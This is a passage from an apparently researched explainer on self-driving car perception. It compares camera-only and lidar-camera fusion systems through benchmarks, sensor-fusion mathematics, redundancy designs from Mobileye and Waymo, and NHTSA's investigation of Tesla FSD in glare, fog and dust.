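If detection software places a lorry a metre too near, the car brakes slightly early, but if it places the lorry a metre too far away, the car may hit it. Ordinary detection scores treat the two errors alike. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that also measures whether the detected box covers the side of the object facing the car and is no farther away than the object itself.

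Their earlier work compared detectors' scores with how often a simulated car using each detector crashed. The correlation was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for a combination of NDS and the safety measure. Squaring these figures shows that mAP accounts for about half of the differences in crash rates, NDS for two-thirds and the combined score for 86%. Cars with higher-scoring detectors tended to crash less, but a gap of a few points in NDS could easily disappear or grow once a car acts on the detections. Liao and colleagues also retrained a network that handles both perception and planning, giving more weight to the near side of each object. Its collision rate fell by nearly 30% with the same sensors.

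Researchers can test the driving itself in two ways. In an open-loop test, a model plans a path for a recorded scene, and they measure how far the plan is from the path the recorded car took. The plan has no effect on the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a car, usually in a simulator, and its steering and braking change the situations it must respond to.

### Waymo's camera-only experiment

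Waymo itself has run a large open-loop test of camera-only driving. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapted Google's Gemini language model to plan from camera images, the car's recent movements and an instruction such as "turn left", without lidar, radar or a detailed map. The model wrote out the car's future positions as text. The paper compared it with improved versions of two planners, MotionLM and Wayformer. MotionLM worked from boxes and maps that Waymo had prepared with lidar, human labelling and software that could also use later parts of the recording. The table shows the average distance, in metres, between the planned position and the real one after 1, 3 and 5 seconds.

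| Planner | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionLM | 0.045 | 0.266 | 0.696 |
| Wayformer | 0.046 | 0.252 | 0.628 |
| EMMA | 0.032 | 0.248 | 0.681 |
| EMMA with extra training data | 0.030 | 0.225 | 0.610 |
| EMMA with extra data and written reasoning | 0.027 | 0.203 | 0.543 |

The best version of EMMA beat Wayformer by 13.5% at 5 seconds, which is good evidence that camera images contain most of what a planner needs in ordinary traffic. It is weaker evidence about the sensors themselves, because the planners differed in other ways. EMMA's images show brake lights and which way a pedestrian is looking, but Wayformer's list of boxes doesn't. EMMA also lost to Wayformer at 5 seconds when it was trained without extra data from Waymo. That data came from about 203,000 hours of driving, compared with 572 hours in the public set, and EMMA's planning was still improving when the researchers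 had used all of it. This supports Tesla's argument for a large fleet at least as much as its argument for cameras.

Hwang and colleagues also tested EMMA on nuScenes, where the best version's planned path was off by 0.29 metres on average over 3 seconds. Ego-MLP, a much simpler program that receives only the car's own recent motion and no images or lidar, was off by 0.35. UniAD, a well-known camera-based network, was off by 0.66. A car usually carries on as before, so a planner can do well on this test without detecting anything. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call the results of open-loop tests like this one "sometimes unreliable".

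The EMMA paper lists the lack of lidar and radar as a handicap in judging three-dimensional space, and says that fusing them with cameras is hard because far more camera data exists for training. EMMA uses at most four past images from each camera, so it has little memory. It can describe the objects it has detected and the reasons for its plan, but nothing guarantees that these agree with the path it chooses. A faster version ran three times a second, while Tesla reports that its own network produces 36 commands a second. In one example, EMMA was about to move left and missed a distant oncoming vehicle, which it detected in the next image.

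### Removing lidar from the same planner

*WZPlanner* (2026) is a cleaner experiment because it trains the same roadworks planner both with cameras alone and with cameras and lidar. Its developers tuned each version on three real-world scenarios and tested it on a fourth. The scores below combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

| | Cameras only | Cameras and lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.840 | 0.844 |
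| Lanes | 0.895 | 0.882 |
| Work zone | 0.509 | 0.549 |
| Planned path | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Lidar improved recognition of the work zone, though the versions with and without it both did this poorly. It made lane results slightly worse and made no difference to the planned path. Its benefit was even smaller in simulation. With only four scenarios, differences of this size could be due to chance, and equal path scores in one held-out scenario don't show that the two versions would be equally safe over millions of miles.

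Closed-loop tests can reveal faults that have little to do with sensors. *AutoE2E* (2026) trained a camera-based model to imitate recorded driving, then had it drive a car in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. The car hit nothing in five scenes, but it left the road in four of them within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds of the model taking over. The cause was the model's record of how fast the car had been turning. In recorded driving, a car that is turning usually keeps turning, so the model continued its own small errors. When the researchers blanked that record and replayed the scenes, the planned path stayed within about 2 degrees of straight in places where the simulated car had drifted by 5 to 10 degrees. Lidar wouldn't have fixed this weakness, which was described earlier in networks that learn only from good driving. Open-loop tests can't detect it because the recorded car never drifts.

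### Small datasets and private models

The nuScenes test set contains 150 scenes, or 50 minutes of driving, which is about 13 kilometres at the original drives' average speed of 16 kilometres an hour. Waymo's camera-only test set lasts 27 minutes. Both are too short to show whether software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles or every million, a difference that would decide whether a company could remove the driver.

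Caesar and colleagues chose busy and awkward scenes, including roadworks and jaywalkers, so the recordings are harder than ordinary driving. But the recordings include only about an hour of rain and 40 minutes of night. The most common type of object appears 10,000 times as often as the rarest, and the detection test reduces the 23 types to ten by merging similar ones and leaving out some rare ones. A mattress on a motorway or a lorry on its side may not appear at all, and a system gets no credit for detecting anything outside the ten types.

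Most importantly, nobody outside Tesla can run its network on these recordings. The public camera-only systems learn from a few hours of driving recorded by six 1.4-megapixel cameras. Tesla trains a much larger network on far more driving video from sharper cameras, so its network may be far more accurate than RoPETR. Waymo's current perception software is also private and probably exceeds the public lidar systems for similar reasons. The published gap measures what researchers can do with the same small set of recordings, and the gap between the two companies' cars could be wider or narrower.

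## How are sensors combined, and can a second sensor make a car less safe?

Networks that combine camera and lidar data, a technique called sensor fusion, beat camera-only networks by about 8 points on recordings from working, carefully aligned sensors. On the road, a sensor can get dirty, slip out of alignment or detect something that isn't there, and the software then has to determine which data to use. Musk argues that this makes a car with several kinds of sensor less safe than one with cameras alone. Whether he is right depends mostly on how engineers combine the sensors.

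### Averaging two distances

Suppose a camera network estimates that a car is 104 metres away, with a typical error of 4 metres, and a lidar measures 100 metres, with a typical error of 0.05 metres. A plain average of 102 metres would be much worse than the lidar's figure. The standard method instead weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error. The camera gets a weight of 1/4² = 0.0625 and the lidar gets 1/0.05² = 400. The lidar therefore has 99.98% of the total weight, and the combined distance is 100.0006 metres. The typical error of the combined figure is

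1 / √(1/4² + 1/0.05²) = 0.049996 metres

so the camera improves the distance by four thousandths of a millimetre. It contributes more to other measurements. At 100 metres, one pixel of the earlier camera covers 5 centimetres from side to side, while the points of the finest lidar described earlier are 17 centimetres apart. Two sensors of equal accuracy also help each other more. Two independent estimates with errors of 4 metres combine into one with an error of 2.8.

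By this formula, adding a noisy sensor never increases the error, because its weight is so small. But the formula assumes that the sensors' errors are independent and that the software has accurate estimates of their size. If the lidar's pulse reflects off spray 60 metres ahead, software that still gives the lidar 99.98% of the weight will place the car 40 metres too near, whereas the camera alone would have been 4 metres off.

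Well-designed software therefore checks whether the two readings are compatible before averaging them. Here they differ by 44 metres, 11 times the difference that ordinary errors would typically cause, so they probably come from different objects. A Kalman filter, a widely used method, repeats the weighting each time a new reading arrives, treating its own prediction of the object's current position as one more measurement.

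### Where in the software the sensors meet

Engineers can combine the sensors' raw data, the features that networks extract from the data, or the finished detections. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) calls these early, deep and late fusion.

Early fusion usually starts from the lidar points. The software finds the pixel each point falls on, attaches that pixel's colour or features to the point, and passes the enriched points to a lidar detector. This combines the sensors while all the lidar's detail is still available, but it ignores every pixel that no point landed on. The pedestrian 100 metres away in the earlier example filled 340 pixels and returned about 56 lidar points, so the software would discard about five-sixths of the pixels. If a black car returns no points, the software has nothing to attach its image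 to. Early fusion also needs the camera and lidar to be precisely aligned. If the camera is misaligned by 1 degree, the image shifts by 35 pixels, or 1.7 metres at 100 metres, so the software attaches the background's colours to the pedestrian's points.

Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and merges the two lists of objects. If one sensor fails, the other's list is still available. But each detector discards uncertain detections before the merge. Suppose that only 1% of the places a detector checks contain a pedestrian, and that the camera and lidar detectors each rate a faint shape as 40% likely to be one. Each rating raises the chance from 1% to 40%, so if the detectors make independent mistakes, the two ratings together imply a chance of about 98%. If both detectors drop everything they rate below 50%, however, the merged list won't include the pedestrian. Yu and colleagues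 add that the merging step is hard to train together with the detectors, and that engineers have more separate programs to maintain.

Deep fusion comes between these stages, and the best-known example is the network that Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) presented in *BEVFusion*. "BEV" stands for bird's-eye view, the overhead view that Tesla also uses. The network works in these steps:

1. One part of the network extracts features from the camera images and another extracts features from the lidar points.
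2. For each camera feature, the network estimates how likely each of many distances is. It spreads the feature along the line of sight in those proportions and adds up the results on an overhead grid.
3. It flattens the lidar features onto the same grid, using their measured positions.
4. It stacks the two sets of features in each cell.
5. A further network processes the stacked grid, and can correct small misalignments where step 2 misjudged a distance.
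6. Separate heads detect objects or draw a map.

BEVFusion can use every pixel, whether or not a lidar point landed on it, and it keeps weak evidence from both sensors until the last step. Liu and colleagues reported that earlier methods needed 1.9 times as much computing. But the network in step 5 learns from recordings in which the lidar is almost always right, so it may rely on the lidar too heavily.

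Later designs combine the two sets of features differently. CMT keeps the camera and lidar features separate and gives the detector both. SparseFusion runs a detection branch for each sensor and exchanges only a little information between the branches. UniBEV builds both grids with an attention method and then takes their weighted average.

### When only one sensor reports an obstacle

Averaging doesn't help when the lidar reports an obstacle and the camera reports nothing. The software then needs the chance that the obstacle is real, which Bayes' rule gives. Call the reporting sensor 1 and the silent sensor 2. Each has a miss rate m, the share of real obstacles it fails to report, and a false-alarm rate f, the share of empty scenes in which it reports something. If the sensors' mistakes are independent,

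odds after = odds before × (1 − m₁)/f₁ × m₂/(1 − f₂)

As an example with invented rates, suppose that one scene in 1,000 contains an obstacle. In clear daylight the camera misses 5% of obstacles and the lidar misses 1%, and each raises a false alarm in 0.1% of empty scenes. If the lidar reports an obstacle, the odds that one is there rise by a factor of 990, which makes the probability about 50%. If the camera detects nothing in the same scene, the odds fall by a factor of 20, which makes the probability 4.7%. The table shows the results of changing one or two rates at a time.

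| Conditions | Reports an obstacle | Reports nothing | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Lidar | Camera | 4.7% |
| Dark road: camera misses 50% | Lidar | Camera | 33% |
| Heavy spray: camera misses 20%, lidar false alarms rise to 2% | Lidar | Camera | 1.0% |
| Clear day | Camera | Lidar | 0.9% |
| Black tyre on the road: lidar misses 30% | Camera | Lidar | 22% |

Whether to brake also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a collision is 50 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of a collision is above about 2%. It should therefore brake for the lidar's reports on the clear day and the dark road, and for the camera's report of the tyre, but not in the other two cases. A car can also slow down a little and wait for more readings, which is often the best choice when the chance is about 1%. More readings help less if the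 same patch of spray causes the same false alarm each time.

If the software has the correct error rates for each sensor, adding a second sensor can't make its decisions worse on average, because it could ignore that sensor and decide as before. A second sensor can make decisions worse if those rates are wrong. A neural network usually learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor, rather than applying Bayes' rule explicitly. If nearly all the examples come from fine weather, it may give the lidar just as much weight in spray.

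### Musk's claim and the replies

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on a podcast in 2025 that it would be very difficult in the near term to build a camera-only car with "superhuman levels of safety", according to Stocktwits. Musk replied on X that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked which sensor wins when they disagree. He said Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer, and that contention was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways.

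He was wrong about highways. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025) pointed out that Waymo was already running driverless tests on freeways with its employees. In February 2026 Waymo (2026) listed "an expanding network of freeways" among the places it served. It suspended freeway trips in November 2026, after the closed-lane incidents described earlier.

The argument is stronger against the radars Tesla removed. A coarse radar that can't tell a bridge from a stopped lorry raises many false alarms. If it raises one in 5% of empty scenes, a detection multiplies the odds of an obstacle by at most 20, compared with 990 for the lidar in the example. Software that gives such a radar too much weight brakes for bridges, and software that mostly ignores it gains little from having it. That may have been a good reason to drop a poor radar, but it doesn't apply to a lidar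 with few false alarms.

Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, replied that sensors don't simply contradict each other. Each has a margin of error, he argued, and combining them gives a better estimate than any one sensor alone. He noted that people locate objects with their eyes, ears and touch, and that aircraft combine radar with other sensors. Electrek disputed Musk's claim but conceded that badly combined data adds noise and makes driving harder.

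Waymo says its software combines data from all its sensors instead of choosing one to trust. Dolgov told Startup School that the combined view is "vastly superior to what you get with any one sensor", as reported in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). He acknowledged that more sensors bring "higher complexity", according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said the company found while training its models that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them removed. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported this without figures, and noted that the standards Waymo wants would favour the company.

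At a conference in 2025, Waymo also played a video of one of its cars avoiding a pedestrian whom the cameras had not detected, according to Fortune (2025). Dolgov showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera image was almost blank but the lidar clearly detected a pedestrian at the roadside. These are real benefits, but Waymo chose the clips and has no reason to show one in which a false lidar echo made a car brake.

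Even without lidar and radar, Tesla's overlapping cameras can disagree with each other. The triggers described earlier flag these contradictions because they often reveal mistakes worth training on. A car with one kind of sensor has fewer disagreements partly because it has fewer ways to detect its errors.

### Tests with damaged or missing sensors

Researchers have tested Musk's claim indirectly by damaging the data from one sensor and measuring how well a fused network still detects objects. Yu and colleagues did this with the nuScenes recordings, testing two kinds of single-sensor detector and several fused ones, including MVX-Net and TransFusion, none of them trained to expect faults. The table shows mean average precision out of 100. The last column gives the score of a detector that uses only the sensor with undamaged data.

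| Fault | MVX-Net (fused) | TransFusion (fused) | Detector using only the healthy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 66.9 | 56.8 (lidar) or 34.9 (cameras) |
| Cameras out of alignment | 50.8 | 66.5 | 56.8 (lidar) |
| Half the camera images frozen | 48.3 | 65.9 | 56.8 (lidar) |
| Dirt on the lenses | 45.5 | 65.5 | 56.8 (lidar) |
| Only the front camera working | 17.5 | 64.4 | 56.8 (lidar) |
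| Half the lidar scans frozen | 35.2 | 33.4 | 34.9 (cameras) |
| Half the objects return no lidar points | 34.0 | 34.6 | 34.9 (cameras) |
| Lidar covers only 120 degrees ahead | 17.6 | 20.3 | 34.9 (cameras) |
| No lidar data | 0 | 0 | 34.9 (cameras) |

This is the best published evidence for Musk's claim. MVX-Net beat the lidar-only detector by 4 points when its sensors were healthy, but did worse than that detector under every camera fault. Misaligned cameras made it perform worse than having no cameras, which is what "contention" should mean. TransFusion resisted camera faults much better, mainly because it used the cameras so little; adding them had improved its NDS by only 1.5 points. Without lidar data, neither network detected anything, even with working cameras.

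Other details are more favorable to fusion. Cameras made up for some of the damage from the same partial lidar faults, with TransFusion averaging 26.9 and the lidar-only detector 23.4. Yu and colleagues also applied each fault to the whole test set, although such faults are rare on the road.

Retraining on damaged data can repair some of the weakness. It raised MVX-Net's average score under camera faults from 44.3 to 49.1, but lowered its score with healthy sensors from 61.0 to 59.4 and its average under lidar faults from 26.4 to 24.6.

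*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared five deep-fusion networks under ten kinds of simulated damage, including fog, snow, motion blur and lost lidar beams, and measured what share of its normal NDS each network kept. CMT kept the most, 86.5%, and DeepInteraction kept the least, 79.5%. In fog, CMT kept 80.6% and DeepInteraction 58.3%. DeepInteraction mixes camera and lidar features early, so noise from one sensor spreads to the other's features. CMT keeps them separate, and its developers trained it with one sensor's data hidden at random. Beemelmanns and colleagues think this training helped, but the networks differ in too many ways to prove it.

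In a more controlled experiment, *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) modified BEVFusion by replacing the stacking in step 4 with a plain average of the two sensors' features. If a sensor is missing, the network passes on the other sensor's features unchanged. The later parts of the network were also trained on each scene once with both sensors, once with lidar alone and once with cameras alone. The scores are again mean average precision.

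| Network | Both sensors | Cameras lost | Lidar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |

The new training did not reduce performance when both sensors worked, and it nearly removed the harm from losing the cameras. Performance still fell drastically when the lidar was lost. On the same 150 scenes, NVIDIA's recent camera-only network scored 60.9, far above even UniBEV, which did best of the three without lidar. The poor results without lidar may be partly because Essl and colleagues kept the camera part of the network fixed during the new training, so that part was never trained to judge distance well by itself.

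A total loss of lidar data is the easiest fault to handle, because the software can notice that no data is arriving and switch to a separate camera-only network or stop the car. Partial faults are more dangerous. Yu and colleagues show a lidar recording from a rainy day in which a white car has a normal number of points and the black car beside it has almost none. The lidar is working, and nothing in its data shows that a car is missing.

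### Keeping the sensors apart

One way to avoid this dependence is to build separate systems and compare only their conclusions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper by Mobileye engineers, proposed this partly because it would make safety much easier to prove. Its target was at most one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. An American driver, who spends fewer than 300 hours a year on the road, would take more than 3 million years to drive that long. Testing for such a low accident rate directly would take at least a billion hours of recordings.

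One proposed design uses three subsystems, each using different technology and developed separately. The car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of them report danger, so it misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose that each subsystem misses a danger with probability p in an hour of driving. If the subsystems fail independently, each of the three possible pairs fails together with probability p², so the car's miss rate is at most 3p². The same reasoning gives at most 3p² for "ghosts", which are dangers that don't exist, so the total error rate is at most 6p². Setting 6p² to one in a billion gives a p of about one in 77,000. Engineers could check each subsystem against that rate with around 100,000 hours of recordings instead of a billion.

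The paper multiplies the bound by a factor c, making it 6cp², to allow for subsystems that are not quite independent. Suppose two sensors each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard once in a million. Now suppose 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both sensors. The shared misses come to 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The remaining misses coincide by chance about 0.9 times in a million, so both sensors miss about 51 hazards in a million, and c is about 51. If the shared fraction stayed at 5%, making both sensors ten times better would reduce the joint misses only about tenfold, instead of a hundredfold.

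The rule for combining the sensors matters as much. The table assumes that each sensor misses one hazard in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one empty scene in 1,000.

| Rule for braking | Misses per million hazards, independent | Misses per million, 5% with a common cause | False alarms per million empty scenes, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two sensors, either reports | 1 | 51 | 1,999 |
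| Two sensors, both must report | 1,999 | 1,949 | 1 |
| Three sensors, at least two report | 3 | 53 | 3 |

A second sensor can make a car less safe even when both sensors work as designed. If the software brakes only when both detect a hazard, it misses almost twice as many hazards as it would with one sensor. If it brakes whenever either detects one, it responds to false alarms from both. A needless emergency stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. Three subsystems reduce both kinds of mistake but cost more to build.

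They defend their assumption of independence by arguing that sensors fail in different ways. Metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras, and bad weather affects cameras much more than radar. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to detect objects that aren't there, which would at least make the car slow down. The fog experiment by Ikeda and colleagues weakens this defence, because the thickest fog hid most of the lidar echoes from real cars, so lidar can miss objects too.

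Sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to weather. A parked van can hide a child from every sensor on the car, one power fault can switch off several sensors, and two networks trained on the same wrong labels will make the same mistake. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) concludes that engineers have to judge independence across the whole system, because testing one sensor at a time can't reveal these shared causes. A camera-only car is more exposed to them, since low sun or a dirty road can affect several cameras at once.

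Mobileye later settled on two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only lidar and radar. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua (2018), argued in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* that fusing the sensors "is good for comfort of driving but is bad for safety". He meant that fusion improves the estimates needed for smooth driving but makes the sensors' mistakes harder to separate. Mobileye says that keeping the subsystems separate reduces the recordings needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

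Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, doubted such savings. In an article that MacSurfer carried, he said that the software that merges the two results can have its own bugs, and that combining systems multiplies the ways they can fail. His objection is fair, because the calculation treats the merging step as perfect.

Majority voting needs at least three systems, and it works only for yes-or-no questions. If three systems each draw the lane in a different place, no two agree. Mobileye's newer design, called Primary, Guardian and Fallback, deals with this. The primary system produces a result, such as the position of the lane, and the guardian checks whether it is acceptable. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's result. The car goes wrong only if two of the three fail together, for example if the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its result. The design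 answers Musk's question about which sensor wins when they disagree, but it fails if a common cause makes both the primary and the guardian wrong.

### How Waymo combines its sensors

Waymo fuses its sensors inside a neural network instead of keeping them apart. It described the design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025), and later talks added details. The system works in these steps:

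1. As data arrives from the sensors, Waymo's own chip handles errors in it, according to ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of a talk at a chip conference.
2. Each kind of sensor has its own encoder, and the Sensor Fusion Encoder merges their features over time. It produces a list of objects, with their types, and learned features that describe the scene in more detail.
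3. A slower network, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets the camera images. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, for example, this network can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.
4. The World Decoder uses the output of both networks to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path.
5. A separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

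Waymo trains the networks in steps 2 to 4 together, so the fusion encoder learns which information the planner needs. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the encoder matches lidar measurements to camera pixels to locate each object, and engineers can test it alone by comparing its list of objects with what they know was in the scene. The article says that without the fusion encoder, Waymo's system would be very similar to Tesla's.

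This design is a form of deep fusion, so it could rely too heavily on one sensor, a weakness found in the tests. Waymo probably trains for missing sensors, and one case suggests that its system can work without some of them. Dolgov showed a car that had caught a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove and drove back to its depot using its other sensors. In Waymo's newest cars, short-range lidars cover the same areas as the cameras, and each camera has a cleaning system. But Waymo hasn't published how well its encoder detects objects with the lidar or the cameras switched off, or how often its sensors disagree.

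Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the validation layer independent and "a hard backstop". The layer is independent of the network that plans the path, so it protects against a bad plan. But Waymo hasn't said that the layer has its own perception, and its 2025 account says that the objects and maps its model produces help with the safety check. If the fusion encoder misses a pedestrian, a check that relies on the encoder's list of objects will miss the pedestrian too. Mobileye's separate camera and lidar-radar systems protect against that mistake, but they can't combine weak camera evidence with weak lidar or radar evidence the way Waymo's network can.

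## What happens to a camera-only car in glare, fog and darkness?

When glare, fog or darkness degrades a camera-only car's images, its software must judge from those same images how far ahead it can still detect things, then slow down, warn the driver or stop. Each condition damages images differently, and software can recover more from some kinds of damage than from others.

### What each condition does to the image

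Each pixel in a camera collects light for a few milliseconds and turns it into electric charge. Light arrives as separate particles called photons, at irregular intervals, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N from one image to the next. Software can pick out a pedestrian only if the pedestrian's pixels differ from the background by clearly more than this variation, called noise, or if it can average enough pixels to reduce the noise.

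Suppose a pixel can hold 10,000 photons. In ordinary light it collects 1,000 from the road, or 800 from a pedestrian in dark clothes. The difference of 200 is about six times the noise, which is 32. When the sun is low and ahead, the windscreen and lens scatter some of its light across the image. If this adds 8,000 photons to every pixel, the difference is still 200 but the noise rises to about 95. If it adds 9,500, both pixels saturate, meaning they fill up and record the same value, and the pedestrian disappears from the image. A shorter exposure can prevent saturation, but it shrinks the difference faster than the noise.

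Fog droplets scatter away some of the light coming from an object and scatter light from elsewhere into the camera. Under the definition of visibility given earlier for lidar, an object at distance d keeps a fraction 0.05^(d/V) of its contrast with the background, where V is the visibility. When visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast, a car 100 metres away keeps 5% and one 150 metres away keeps about 1%. In daylight, software can amplify weak contrast and may detect a car slightly farther away than a person could. At night, the headlights also light up the droplets, which adds glare. Airborne dust reduces contrast in much the same way.

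In the dark, the camera depends mostly on headlights. The amount of their light that reaches an object and the number of pixels the object covers both fall with the square of its distance, so the camera receives a sixteenth as much of that light from an object twice as far away. It can't make up for this with a long exposure, because a car at motorway speed moves almost a metre in a thirtieth of a second and nearby objects would blur.

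### How far ahead a car must see

At 29 metres per second (65 miles per hour), a car that takes half a second to react travels 14.5 metres before it starts braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared then takes 29² / (2 × 7), or 60 metres. The car therefore needs about 75 metres to stop, and must slow down whenever it can't detect an obstacle that far away. If glare hides a stopped lorry until it is 50 metres away, the car will still be travelling at about 18.5 metres per second when it hits the lorry. On a wet road, where braking may reach only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 120 metres to stop.

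The highest speed from which a car can stop within a distance D is

v = a × (√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

where a is the braking and t the delay. The table compares a car that brakes for itself after half a second with one that warns a driver, who is assumed to need 2.5 seconds to understand the warning and brake.

| Distance at which the obstacle becomes detectable | Car brakes itself | Car warns the driver |
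|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 123 km/h | 86 km/h |
| 75 m | 105 km/h | 70 km/h |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 30 m | 62 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 24 km/h |

A warning that comes only when an obstacle appears is nearly useless at motorway speed. It has to come earlier, when visibility worsens and before anything is in the way.

### Detecting a bad view

When a car's software detects no vehicle ahead, the road may be empty or the cameras may be unable to make out the traffic. Degradation detection software tells these cases apart by checking for signs such as saturated areas in the image or lane lines that fade out sooner than they should. When it detects a problem, it warns the driver or changes how the car drives.

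Engineers have to choose how much evidence should trigger a warning. Suppose the view is dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and the software catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the good ones. Drivers would then get about ten false warnings for every real one, and many would learn to ignore the warnings. A stricter trigger would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the bad minutes.

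### The federal investigation

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began investigating how FSD handles poor visibility on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. The investigation (preliminary evaluation PE24031) covered about 2.4 million cars.

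Three weeks later, NHTSA sent Tesla its first questions in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), which defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear. A footnote gives general rain and darkness as examples of conditions that a car may be able to clear with its wipers and headlights. The case is therefore more about glare, fog, dust and smoke than ordinary night driving.

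On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, reports that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

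The pedestrian died on 28 November 2023, and Tesla filed its crash report seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day it began developing an update to its degradation detection. Tesla told investigators that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes had the cars been running it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the opening summary of the new case, raises concerns about both the original and the updated software. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also planned to study six more recent incidents.

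NHTSA narrowed the alleged defect between the two stages. In 2024 it was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, and now it is a failure to detect the problem and warn the driver. FSD (Supervised) could meet that requirement by giving the driver enough warning to take over. A Robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it has to slow down or stop by itself.

### "Radar Saves Us" and Tesla's answers

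On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. The fourth concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had supplied during the first stage. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA calls the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system and to the conditions in all nine crashes. It asked Tesla for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind the document, and to explain how it relates to any design changes.

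Nobody outside Tesla and the agency has published what the document contains. Electrek thinks it almost certainly holds a Tesla analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but the title doesn't indicate whether the analysis covered these conditions, how large the benefit was or whether Tesla's engineers accepted it. NHTSA's description carries more weight because its investigators had the document.

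Other requests would fill some of the gaps in public knowledge of Tesla's cameras. The agency asked for:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, or comparable test data
- the time between an obscured view appearing, the software recognising it, the alert and FSD switching off
- the number of correct and false triggers for two pieces of Tesla's software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker"
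- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
- any changes made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility

The last two concern the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. A quieter alert would bother drivers less but be easier to overlook.

The letter also lists 15 public statements about FSD and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", replying to a post about its problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA suspects that some drivers in the nine crashes didn't know that FSD's view was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

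Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, it asked for more time on eight requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those to 23 September. By 5 December, no answer was public, and NHTSA had neither announced a recall nor closed the case. If Tesla failed to answer fully, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

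The public may never read Tesla's answers to NHTSA. Tesla filed its first response in December 2024 and, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret permanently because competitors could use it to improve their own technology. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that a later response was entirely confidential, so no public version exists. Some secrecy is normal in defect cases, but here it covers the evidence that would best show how well cameras work in poor visibility.

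### What direct photon counting can restore

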